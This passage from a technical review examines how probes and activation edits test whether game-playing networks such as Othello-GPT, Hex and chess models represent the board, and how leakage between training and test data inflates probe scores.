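Li and colleagues made such changes with their nonlinear probe. They kept its weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activations x until the probe gave a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square:

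x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, L is its error when B′ counts as the correct board, and α is the step size. The researchers edited only the vector at the latest move, and repeated the edit after every layer from the fourth to the last. Editing a single layer may not be enough. In one example, they changed the colour of the disc on C4, but after the next layer the probe's prediction returned to the original colour. The new colour persisted only after they repeated the edit in later layers.

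They scored each edit by taking the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and adding up the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. The baseline was a null intervention, in which they left the activations unchanged but still scored the predictions against the altered board.

| Test boards | Errors, null intervention | Errors, edited activations |
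|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

The low error rate on unreachable boards is hard to reconcile with the idea that the nonlinear probe worked out the board from a record of the moves and the edit replaced one record with another. No sequence of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so the edit would have no legal record to substitute.

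Nanda and colleagues obtained the same effect without gradient descent. Their linear probe used relative labels, so it had one weight vector for "mine", one for "theirs" and one for "empty" on each square. To change a square, they added the vector for its new label, multiplied by a constant, to the activations after every layer:

x′ = x + αw

This edit changed the colour of a disc about as reliably as Li and colleagues' method, with 0.10 errors against 2.72 for the null intervention. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, which left 0.02 errors. In a third test, they used a probe that detects which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracted its vector to undo a flip. This worked less completely, reducing the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

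These edits show that changing the represented board changes the predicted moves, but not that the network always needs the represented board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network increasingly often identified all legal moves at an earlier layer than a probe could read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet when they edited the represented board in 1,000 endgame positions, the predictions still changed to match, with 0.11 errors on average. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and combines them.

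### Hex positions that require a concept

Lovering and colleagues tested whether their Hex network used particular patterns by choosing its input positions instead of changing its activations. They also probed the network and compared the results with a control on shuffled boards. For each pattern, they built 100 positions in which the network could win only by using that pattern. To test a bridge, they connected its two pieces to opposite edges of the board, so that the bridge was the last gap in a winning chain. The opponent then played in one of the bridge's two open cells. The network won if it played in the other cell, while any other move would let the opponent win with its own chain.

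Some of the patterns concern moves to avoid. For example, a "dead" cell cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it, so the network passed the test if it left the cell empty for the rest of the game. By the end of training, the network could use all the patterns that help a player to connect. It began to pass these tests earlier in training when it was combined with its search algorithm. A probe tests only the network, so its results should be compared with those obtained without search.

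A network that fails such a test cannot use the pattern when it needs to. Passing is weaker evidence, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. In every test of a helpful pattern, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so a network that had only learned to block such chains might pass without recognising bridges. They also did not check whether the network misplays the bridge on the boards where the probe misses it, and they did not change the activations that the probe reads. The probe and the behaviour could therefore depend on different information.

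### Chess networks whose moves do not follow the probe

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for cases where a network's moves and the probed board disagree. They trained 24 chess networks on six collections of games with four training methods. The networks trained on the largest collections predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Balogh and Jelasity then had an adversary play White against each network, using only legal moves. The adversary succeeded if the network ever answered with an illegal move.

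The table compares five ways of choosing White's moves. It gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which each succeeded, for networks trained on 10 million random games. The network in the last column learned to predict both the next move and, through a linear probe on its last layer, the board.

| White plays the legal move that ... | Trained on moves | Trained on moves and board |
|---|---|---|
| makes an illegal reply most probable | 97.2 | 97.6 |
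| comes up at random | 67.3 | 69.9 |
| maximises the board probe's error | 54.1 | 52.8 |
| the network considers least likely | 51.6 | 39.4 |
| the network considers most likely | 17.2 | 19.2 |

If the network used the board representation that the probe reads to choose its moves, positions that confuse the probe should also lead to illegal moves. But against all 12 networks trained on random games, White did worse by attacking the probe than by playing at random. Training the network and the probe together was meant to improve this representation, but it made little difference to the strongest attack.

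Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. If the network had used a mistaken board, they should have been. For the network trained to predict moves in 16 million human games, this was true of only 19% of the illegal moves that the attack on the probe produced. In the other cases, the probe's board already ruled the move out, but the network predicted it anyway. (One sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but the table's caption and the conclusion support this reading.)

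Finally, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activations would most affect the move prediction, and did the same for the probe. The two directions were almost at right angles in all 24 networks. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has at most a limited causal link to the predicted moves.

This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because they probed only the last layer. Only a linear map turns that layer's activations into the prediction, so the network has no layers left in which to work out moves from a board. Li and colleagues found that editing only the deepest layers of Othello-GPT changed the represented board but not the moves, because too little computation remained. A chess network could likewise use the board in its middle layers and still have an unused copy in its last layer. The attacks also select the rare positions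 where the network fails, and these may not show how it chooses moves in ordinary games.

### Editing a chess network

Another study from the same year supports the idea that the layer matters. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes edits to a chess network of the same depth and width, a 12-layer transformer trained on 94 million online games. For each test position, the researchers found the piece that the network was most likely to move, then tried to remove it from the network's representation of the board by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece on that square.

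The abstract reports an "88% success rate" for linear probes and 41% for probes based on sparse autoencoders. These are not shares of successful edits. They are the average probability that the network gave to moves that were legal once the piece was gone. Without any edit, this average was already 41.0%, because the network usually gives some probability to moves with other pieces. The sparse autoencoders therefore achieved almost nothing, while the linear probes achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement:

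(0.888 − 0.410) / (1 − 0.410) ≈ 0.81

The researchers also added random vectors of the same length as the probe's. The network's top move stayed the same in 98.75% of cases after these random edits, compared with 0.05% after the probe's edit. Without this control, the size of the change alone might have explained the effect of the probe's edit.

The linear probes read the board best in layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. The researchers suggest that an edit is less effective if it is made before the network has computed the board state or after the network has used it. A study that tested only the last layer could easily miss this pattern.

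### Why a newly trained probe matters

Jiang argues that deleting the one direction a probe uses doesn't show whether the network needs the information the probe detects, because that information is usually still there afterward. Many studies rely on this test. They take a large drop in performance to show that the network needs the information, and no drop to show that it doesn't.

Suppose a network stores a fact y twice, so that its activations are (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. What happens to the output depends on which copy the later layers use:

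- If they use the first copy, performance collapses, although the fact is still available in the activations.
- If they use the second copy, performance does not change, although the network may depend entirely on the fact.

A researcher can detect the problem by training a new probe on the altered activations. Jiang did this in small networks trained on the parity, bracket and S₃ tasks. Each experiment covered one network on one task, with four training runs. After a single deletion, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

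Jiang then used the repeated deletion from *Amnesic Probing* and reached the opposite conclusion. On parity and S₃, deleting one direction had reduced the networks' performance by less than 5%, so they seemed not to depend on the information. Deleting directions until linear probes failed, or up to a limit of 100, removed between 78% and 98% of the performance above chance in nine of ten network–task combinations. Random deletions of the same size removed at most 4%.

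For the bracket task, the size of the deletion distorted the comparison. The procedure deleted 100 of the activations' 128 dimensions, which removed 93% of the transformer's performance above chance, but deleting 100 random directions also removed 59%. With 32 directions deleted, the losses were 83% and 4%, which is much clearer evidence that the probed information mattered. Jiang therefore recommends comparing networks at the same number of deleted directions.

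This criticism applies to deletions and does not undermine the Othello edits. Nanda and colleagues added a vector and checked whether the network predicted the legal moves of a specific altered board. They did not rely on a drop in performance to infer that the network needs the board. Leftover copies of the old board would make such an edit less likely to work, so they cannot explain its success.

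### Controls for an intervention, and what failure means

The controls an intervention needs depend on what it is meant to show. If the only evidence is that performance fell, a researcher has to compare deleting the probe's directions with deleting the same number of random ones. Ideally, the activations should also vary by the same amount along both sets, because deleting a direction along which they hardly vary changes them little. In one of Jiang's larger networks, a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction for parity than along a random one. Deleting that direction had almost no effect, but this could not show whether the network used parity.

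An edit with a specific predicted result needs the null intervention as its baseline, as the 41% for chess shows. A random vector of equal length is also a useful control, but it matters less in Othello, because a random change is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a chosen board. Researchers also have to read and change activations at the same point in the network. The usual software for Mamba returns each layer's output in two parts, and Jiang found that mistaking one part for the whole changed the activations by 31% to over 90% of their size.

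Even a successful edit can be misleading evidence about what the network uses. Jiang cites 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the output as if a feature had changed, but acted through a parallel pathway that the network did not normally use. Edits that work well only at unusually high strength are especially suspect. In the chess preprint, vectors ten times longer than the chosen setting made the network produce nonsense.

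A failed intervention shows only that a particular change at a particular place did not alter the output. Edits with sparse autoencoders failed on the same chess network in which linear edits worked, so they failed because of the direction edited, not because the network doesn't use the board position. An intervention can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries before the last layer, and when they hid the word to be predicted, deleting phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers. In Jiang's 160-million-parameter Pythia model, a probe read the bracket count best at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

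When deleting information does not harm a network's performance, the result is more informative if a newly trained probe confirms that the information has gone. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe trained after 23 deletions could predict parity only 51.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but the Mamba network still solved the task as well as before. This suggests that the network did not need parity in linear form at that layer, though it might still have used a nonlinear version that the deletions missed.

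## How much leakage between training and test positions inflates scores

Except for interventions, the comparisons described so far rely on a probe's accuracy on test data and assume that the probe was not trained on the test answers. Leakage breaks this assumption. It can also distort the comparison between a trained network and a randomised one. If the trained network makes positions from the same game easier to match, leakage widens the accuracy gap between the two.

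Five routes matter most when researchers probe networks trained on games.

| Route | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from one game are on both sides of the split | Count the test positions whose game also occurs in training | Put whole games on one side |
| Different games share an opening | Count the test positions whose exact move sequence occurs in training | Drop them, or keep all games with the same opening on one side |
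| Boards are mirrored or rotated copies | Turn every board to a standard orientation and count the matches | Keep all orientations of a game on one side |
| Scaling or PCA uses all rows | Refit it on the training rows and compare the scores | Fit it on the training rows only |
| The researcher picks the best layer or probe on the test set | Score the chosen one again on new games | Choose on a third set of games and test once |

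(PCA, or principal component analysis, compresses the activations into the few directions along which they vary most.)

A game-level split, which puts all positions from one game on the same side, also has to apply to any data held out within the training set. Many libraries hold out random training rows to decide when to stop training. If those rows come from the same games as the remaining training rows, the probe may train for too long, which can lower the final test score but does not inflate it.

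### What copying a neighbouring board would score

Under the random 80/20 split that Li and colleagues used, the chance that a validation position in the middle of a game has a neighbour one move earlier or later in the training data is

1 − 0.2² = 96%

An Othello move fills one square and flips f discs, so 63 − f of the 64 squares keep their contents. A probe that matched a test position to a training position one move away and repeated its labels would have an accuracy of (63 − f) / 64.

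| Discs flipped by the move | Squares unchanged | Accuracy of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 61 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 60 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 58 | 90.6% |

If the average move flips two or three discs (an assumption, not a measurement), copying scores about 94–95%, far above the 80% Garg reached with features that ignore flips. Having both neighbours hardly helps, because where they disagree, the probe still has to guess which of the two moves changed the square.

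Copying labels from another position in the same game becomes less accurate as the two positions get further apart. Ten moves fill ten squares, so boards ten moves apart agree on at most 54 of 64 squares, or 84%, even before counting flips. Sampling only a few positions from each game therefore weakens this leak, even without splitting by game.

The calculation also depends on how the discs are labeled. With relative labels, every disc that the move did not flip changes its label, because the other player is now to move. At move 30, copying the previous board would get the 30 empty squares and the flipped discs right, which is about half the board. The board from two moves earlier has the same player to move. If each move flips two discs, that board differs from the current one on at most six squares, so copying it scores at least 90.6%.

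A probe can memorize training labels only if it has enough capacity. A linear probe has 1,536 weights per square, far too few to store the labels of many thousands of separate positions, but a nonlinear probe can store more.

Copying a single neighbour cannot fully explain the 98.3% that Li and colleagues reported for their best nonlinear probe, because every move changes at least two squares, so copying can score at most 96.9%. It could still have contributed if, for instance, the probe copied the colours of old discs and read the newly filled square from the activations. Li and colleagues describe one splitting procedure for all their probes, and the nonlinear probe never scored above 74.6% on the randomised network. If it could match neighbouring positions there, it should have scored much closer to 95%. This is good evidence against large-scale copying but does not rule it out, because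 training may bring positions from the same game closer together.

### A game-level split still repeats the openings

Splitting by game keeps neighbouring positions from the same game in the same set, but games in different sets can still share an opening. Two games that begin with the same five moves have identical activations at each of those moves, because later moves do not affect them. If one game is in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe is tested on examples it was trained on.

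The second column of the table counts the move sequences of each length that the rules allow, starting with four first moves and three replies to each. The last column estimates how often a test position's exact move sequence also occurs in the training data under Garg's design. Garg trained his final probes on eight random positions from each of 800 games, or about 107 positions at each move number. If all S sequences of a given length are equally likely, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − 1/S)¹⁰⁷.

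| Moves played | Possible sequences | Sequences after merging mirror images | Chance of an exact match in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 85% |
| 4 | 244 | 61 | 35% |
| 5 | 1,396 | 349 | 7% |

Over a whole game, about 5–6% of the test positions would have an exact match in the training set. Even if the probe labelled all of these perfectly, instead of with its usual error rate of 11%, the score would rise by only 0.6 points. The true effect is probably smaller, since early boards are easy to predict anyway.

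Leakage increases with the amount of training data. If the training set contained every position from a million random Othello games, most test sequences of up to 8 moves would also appear in it, because there are only 390,216 possible sequences of 8 moves. About 14% of test positions would then have a match in the training set. Human games repeat more than random ones because players prefer certain openings.

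Researchers can remove test positions that match training positions, leave out the first few moves of each game, or put all games with the same opening on the same side of the split. Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello games that left out one of the four possible first moves. They did this to guard against memorisation by the network, but the same method works for a probe. Any of these fixes also changes how hard the test is, since removing early positions removes easy ones. Comparing scores on matched and unmatched positions at the same move number is therefore better than comparing the overall score before and after the fix.

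Matches between training and test positions can also reveal labeling errors. The moves determine the board, so if two identical move sequences have different labels, the program that produced the labels has a bug. Different move sequences can lead to the same board, so researchers should match move sequences to find repeated activations and match boards to find repeated labels.

### When mirrored boards matter

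Othello's starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection across either diagonal, but a quarter turn swaps the two colours in the centre. The half turn and the reflections map the four possible first moves onto one another, so the third column of the table is always a quarter of the second.

For Othello-GPT, mirrored games are a minor source of leakage. The network has no built-in geometry, so a game and its mirror image produce different activations. Each square also has its own probe, so even if a reflection moves C4 to D3, the C4 probe cannot use what the D3 probe learned.

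Symmetric copies matter more when one probe predicts a fact about the whole board. In Hex, rotating the board by 180 degrees leaves each player with the same pair of sides, so a board that contains a bridge still contains one and keeps its label. If a researcher adds rotated copies to a dataset before splitting it at random, many test boards will have a rotated version in the training set. How much this helps the probe depends on how similar the network's activations are for the two versions.

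### Two Othello studies that cannot settle the question

The two published designs differ in how they split the data, and their scores differ in the direction that leakage would predict.

| | Li and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|
| What is assigned to each side | Activation–label pairs | Whole games |
| Split | 80% training, 20% validation | 60% fit, 20% selection, 20% test |
| Choice of layer | Validation score reported for every layer | Chosen on the selection games |
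| Best linear probe, absolute labels | 79.6% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear probe, absolute labels | 98.3% | 89.2% |

The nine-point gap between the nonlinear probes should not be attributed to leakage, because the studies differed in other ways. Garg's nonlinear probes had less training data and two hidden layers instead of one. They were also trained on the fifth layer, which scored best on the selection games, while the best layer in the original study was the seventh. The linear probes suggest that the amount of training data matters. A linear probe can hardly memorise individual positions, but it also scored five points lower in Garg's study, where it had 512 activations as input and about 4,700 training positions, or about nine examples per activation.

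An experiment that isolates the split would hold everything else fixed:

1. Set aside some test games and choose the test positions from them.
2. Train one probe on N positions from other games.
3. Train an identical probe on N positions, but take some of them from the test games, excluding the test positions themselves.
4. Score both probes on the same test positions at the same layer.

The difference between the scores is the inflation due to leakage. Repeating the experiment with a larger N would show whether the inflation shrinks as the probe runs out of capacity to memorise. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes would show which published results are most at risk of inflation.

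Garg's linear probe scored 98.6% with a game-level split and the smaller training set, so the finding that a linear probe can read the board with relative labels does not depend on how much leakage inflates scores.

### Choosing the best layer on the test set

Every test score contains some chance variation, so reporting the highest of several scores also selects for luck. If the layers are equally good and the chance errors in their scores are independent, with a standard deviation of σ, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.4σ for eight layers and 1.5σ for nine. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all layers are tested on the same positions and their errors are therefore correlated.

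A small test set makes this costly. With 200 independent test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, σ is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 points

Picking the best of nine equally good layers could therefore add up to 4.2 points. In Garg's Othello experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the nonlinear probe runs from 88.7% to 89.7%, which implies a σ of about 0.26 points. Choosing among nine layers on the test games would have added at most about 0.4 points. He avoided this inflation by choosing the layer, and the type of probe for each square, on the selection games. He then retrained on the fit and selection games together and used the test games once.

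Li and colleagues had no third set for choosing a layer, but they published every layer's score, and the scores varied too little between random seeds for a lucky choice of layer to matter. Picking a result that scored well by luck is a greater risk in searches through thousands of autoencoder features, like those described earlier.

### Measured effects in tabular data

Researchers have measured leakage most systematically on tabular data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports 29 experiments on up to 2,047 datasets with two possible labels. Each experiment compared a correct procedure with a copy that differed in one leaky step, using the same data and splits. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) uses a similar paired design with eight datasets, three kinds of classifier and 600 comparisons. The table gives the average change in AUROC, with one point equal to 0.01.

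| Leaky step | Source | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling, PCA or similar steps fitted on all rows | Roth | Below +0.5 |
| Scaling fitted on all rows | Sharma | −0.01 |
| Gaps filled with medians from all rows | Sharma | −0.11 |
| Best of several models chosen on test data | Roth | +4.0 |
| Best of ten random seeds reported | Roth | +4.5 |
| 20% of test rows copied into training | Sharma | +1.5 |
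| Features chosen using the test labels | Sharma | +1.9 |
| Category averages computed with the test labels | Sharma | +2.4 |

Scaling before the split, a textbook example of leakage, made almost no difference in either study. Several such steps in a row even lowered the scores in Roth's study by 0.7 points. The larger effects came from steps that used the test labels or put test rows into training.

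The scaling result follows from algebra for a linear probe with no penalty on large weights. Scaling replaces an activation x with (x − m)/s, where m is its mean and s its standard deviation. A weight w on the scaled activation has the same effect as a weight w/s on the original one, apart from a constant. The probe can therefore undo any scaling, whichever rows were used to compute m and s. Scaling matters only if training penalizes large weights or stops early.

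PCA is different because it discards information, and the tabular result is less reassuring for it. Roth puts the bias from such steps at roughly the number of features divided by the number of rows. The median dataset had 18 features and the median number of rows was 1,901, a ratio of about 0.01. Garg's Othello probes had 512 activations and 4,700 positions, a ratio of 0.11. Positions from one game resemble one another, so it may be better to divide by the number of games, and with 600 games the ratio is 0.85. The bias could still be small, but results from datasets with a ratio of 0.01 don't establish that. In his single-cell experiments, Garg fitted the PCA on the training rows only, which takes almost no extra work.

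The ratio of features to rows also mattered when researchers selected features using the test labels. Roth found that this had a negligible effect on typical datasets but raised scores by an average of 1.8 points on 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows. Many probing datasets are in this range. To make selection more likely to inflate scores, Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept at most 25 columns. Scores rose by about 2.5 points for logistic regression, which is essentially a linear probe, and 0.7 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

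Copied rows had the opposite pattern, raising the score of random forests by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by 0.65. Roth likewise found that the effect of duplicates grew with a model's capacity to fit individual rows. He divided the average gain by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplicates, this ratio was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, and 1.11 for a single decision tree. With 30% duplicates, the tree's ratio rose to 1.38. The effect on logistic regression was the second smallest among the six models. If probes behave similarly, a random split by position inflates the scores of nonlinear probes more than those of linear ones.

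The gain from reporting the best random seed disappeared by 5,000 rows, as expected if σ shrinks with the size of the test set. Choosing between models on the test data still gave a higher score at 100,000 rows. Roth attributes this remaining gain to real differences between the models rather than inflation.

The baseline that Nanda and colleagues used for Othello is similar to category averages because it relies on label counts from training games. If those counts included the test games, each test label would help to predict itself, which would raise the baseline's score and make the network look worse by comparison. In Sharma's experiment, the categories were random, but the averages still raised AUROC by 5.9 points with two rows per category and by 0.6 points with fifty. A baseline that groups positions by square, move number and the last four moves would therefore be much more exposed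 to this leak than one that uses only square and move number, because its groups would be smaller.

Balancing rare labels before the split can also cause a large leak. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) studied a dataset of telephone customers in which those who leave are the minority. SMOTE, a popular balancing method, creates artificial minority cases by blending real ones. Applying it before the split raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 13.1 points. About 36% of the artificial training cases were blends that involved test rows. Giving the minority more weight before the split produced no comparable inflation, because weighting creates no new rows. Some of a chess probe's 13 classes are rare, so a researcher who wants to balance them should use weights or apply SMOTE after the split.

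### What tables leave out

Neither of the two broad studies tested the main leak in Othello, which comes from neighbouring boards. Sharma copied exact rows and used no neural networks or grouped splits, and Roth calls grouped and non-tabular data an open question. Neighbouring boards are not exact copies, which should make the inflation smaller than in Sharma's test. But a random split would put a neighbour of almost every test board in the training set, whereas Sharma copied only a fifth of the test rows, and this should make the inflation larger. The 1.5 points therefore cannot be used even as a rough estimate for Othello.

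Random splits can also leak information when records are dated. They put later records in training and earlier ones in the test set, although a deployed model would never have the later ones. Roth found that this raised AUROC by an average of 2.3 points on the 14 datasets with genuine dates. The effect was close to zero on benchmarks whose records did not really change over time. A researcher who only splits at random cannot notice the problem because they have no lower score to compare with.

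Probes on language models provide some direct evidence about groups. In Gurnee and Tegmark's work on place names, the published split already kept New York locations from the same complex together. When they held out whole boroughs, the probes did only slightly better than chance, according to Garg. Holding out a borough does more than remove leakage, since the probe must also predict coordinates in a region it never trained on. But the result shows that a claim about what a probe has learned can depend strongly on which unit the researcher holds out.

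### Auditing a split after training

A researcher can also check a finished experiment for leakage by removing suspicious test positions and scoring the rest again. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, did this for a system that predicts human chess moves by using a chess engine's evaluations to adjust the predictions of an existing network, Maia-3. The score is the percentage by which Matilda reduces the average of −log q, where q is the probability given to the move the human played.

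The split was fairly careful, with each player's earliest 85% of positions used for training and the last 15% for evaluation. Still, in 10.8% of the evaluation rows, the same player had made the same move in the same position in the training data. The share was 23% for players rated above 3000. In a related set of games, the share was 34.6% in the first ten moves (counting each side's move separately) and 0.7% after the twentieth, which fits the estimate that shared openings affect mainly early positions. Carlson also describes removing exact repeats before training, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the description alone doesn't establish how much overlap remained.

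A second leak occurred when two players in the dataset played each other, because one player's moves could be in training and the opponent's in evaluation. The strictest audit removed every row whose combination of player, position and move occurred in any game that had contributed to training.

| Rows scored | Rated 2800–2900 | Rated 2900–3000 | Rated above 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.3% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
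| Without repeated moves | 4.3% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Without rows found in training games | 3.8% | 10.7% | 24.0% |

Carlson concludes that no measurable part of the gain for the highest-rated players comes from game overlap. That is fair, but the audit would not have detected a loss of three or four points. It left only 3,510 of 36,650 rows in this group, from 43 players, and the 95% interval runs from 17.8% to 30.8%. In the two lower groups, the gain fell by about a tenth, which may be due partly to leakage and partly to the remaining positions being different.

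This audit is closer to a probing study than the tabular results are, because its data are positions from games with real openings. But it does not estimate the effect of splitting positions at random, because the original split already kept all positions from most games on the same side.

### Testing the checks on planted leaks

When a check finds no leak, the check itself may be faulty. For *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public datasets on loan defaults produced at the company zypl.ai, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) wrote eight checks for leaks and tested each one on a reconstruction of the leak it was meant to catch. Some public credit tables, for example, contain columns recorded after the outcome, such as the amount recovered from a defaulted borrower, and a model can use these to "predict" the default. When the researchers test artificial training data, they also search it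 for copies of held-out rows.

Such a test shows that a check can find the leak its designer had in mind, but not whether it can find weaker versions of that leak or leaks nobody thought of.

The method transfers easily to Othello. A researcher can copy 20% of the test positions into the training data and confirm that the overlap check reports 20%. Splitting one copy of the dataset by position instead of by game should trigger the check for shared games, and adding reflected games should trigger the check for mirror images. The researcher can also measure how much the probe gains from exact copies by training it on the training data with the copied positions, then comparing its scores on copied and uncopied test positions, matched by move number. If the scores are the same, the probe has too little capacity to benefit even from exact copies, and near-copies from neighbouring moves are unlikely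 to have inflated its score much.

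## How labels and the choice of positions change the result

In 2022, Li and colleagues used linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, and concluded that Othello-GPT had no simple linear representation of the board. A year later, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the same trained network but labelled each square as mine, theirs or empty, from the perspective of the player to move. They concluded that the network did represent the board linearly.

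### One network under two sets of labels

Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on up to 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the percentage of squares classified correctly at each of the eight stages, numbered 0 to 7.

| Stage | Linear, randomised network | Linear, absolute | Nonlinear, absolute | Linear, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
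| 1 | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

A linear probe with relative labels is more accurate at every stage than even the nonlinear probe with absolute labels. It is also more accurate than guessing the most likely label for each square and move number, which gives 61.8%.

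The scores for the randomised network are too low to serve as a baseline. Always guessing "empty" is right for about 47% of squares, and a properly trained probe should do at least that well. Li and colleagues' linear probes scored 71–73% on their randomised network. Against those scores, the margin is about 26 points instead of 65, although Li and colleagues used absolute labels.

The relative column also seems to be one layer ahead of the others. Stage 0 is supposed to be the vector before the first layer, which contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from filled ones only 76.8% of the time from that vector. A correct choice among three labels also gets "empty or filled" right, so the relative column's 90.9% is too high for stage 0 and probably belongs after the first layer. The shift does not affect the main result, because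 the linear probe with absolute labels never exceeds 75.0% at any stage.

### Why colour needs a product

Take a square with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × s

Suppose the activations contain m and s, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour computes a·m + b·s + d, with weights a and b and a constant d, and predicts "black" when the result is positive.

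| Disc | To move | m | s | Colour | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | Black | a + b + d > 0 |
| Theirs | Black | −1 | +1 | White | −a + b + d < 0 |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | White | a − b + d < 0 |
| Theirs | White | −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + d > 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives 2d > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives 2d < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. This is the earlier example of two activations with matching signs, which a nonlinear probe can handle.

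If the researcher trains the probe only on Black's turns, s is always +1 and colour equals m, so the probe can predict colour with a = 1 and b = d = 0. On White's turns, colour equals −m, so a = −1 works. A probe trained on both players' turns would need a to be 1 and −1 at once. If the four combinations of s and m are equally common, the usual training procedure sets a to zero, and the probe learns nothing about colour from m.

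The argument also predicts roughly how badly the probe should do. It can still use s, because the opponent has just placed a disc and flipped others and therefore tends to have more discs. Let L be the average lead of whoever moved last, and suppose that each move flips f discs. After the next move, the other player leads by 1 + 2f − L. If the average lead stays the same from move to move, L = (1 + 2f)/2. With two flips per move (an assumption), L is 2.5 discs out of an average of 34, so about 53.7% of discs belong to the opponent. A linear probe that recognises empty squares and gives every disc the opponent's colour would score

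0.469 + 0.531 × 0.537 ≈ 75.4%

The best score that Nanda and colleagues measured was 75.0%.

The calculation does not explain why Li and colleagues reached 79.6% with the same kind of probe and labels. Garg's probe scored 74.5%, and its small training set seemed a plausible reason for the gap. But Nanda and colleagues' absolute probe did hardly better than Garg's, so that explanation is weaker if they trained it on as many games as their relative probe.

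Relative labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that stores ownership can therefore use one set of weights for both sides. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads attend only to earlier moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's.

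A probe trained on only one player's turns cannot by itself show whether the network stores ownership or colour. On Black's turns, "mine" and "black" are the same label, so the probe succeeds either way. The evidence for ownership in Othello comes from training probes on both players' turns, where they succeed with relative labels ("mine") but fail with absolute ones ("black").

### Passes and the rule of odd and even moves

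Converting colours to relative labels requires knowing whose turn it is. In the rule Nanda and colleagues describe, black discs are "mine" at odd timesteps and white discs are "mine" at even ones. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a smaller board, implements this in one line of code that flips the sign of every other board. Its author considers preparing the labels properly the most important part of training the probes.

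The rule is correct until a player passes, because Othello-GPT's move list omits passes. Suppose Black plays move 51 and White then has to pass.

| After move | Placed by | Really to move | To move by the rule | Score of a perfect relative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | White | Black | Black | 100% |
| 51 | Black | Black | White | 14.1% |
| 52 | Black | White | Black | 12.5% |
| 53 | White | Black | White | 10.9% |

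After a player passes, the rule swaps "mine" and "theirs" on every disc until someone passes again or the game ends. Only the labels of empty squares stay correct, and after move 51 only 9 of the 64 squares are empty. How much this matters depends on how often players pass.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin converts each board according to the player to move and warns that this is "more subtle than just switching every other state". He describes passes as rare in human play and occasional in random games, mostly near the end, but gives no count.

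The published scores put a limit on the damage, provided that the network keeps track of the real player to move. It probably does. Its top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time, and a network that relied on odd and even moves would often choose moves for the wrong player after a pass. A probe that reads the real board would then lose almost every square in a mislabelled position. The best relative probe was wrong on 0.4% of squares. If all those errors came from late positions with about 58 discs, the share of mislabelled positions would be

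0.004 × 64 / 58 ≈ 0.44%

That is about a quarter of a position per game. If a pass typically spoils the last five positions, at most about one game in 19 can contain a pass. This limit applies only to the tested positions, so passes could be more common if the test left out the last few moves of each game.

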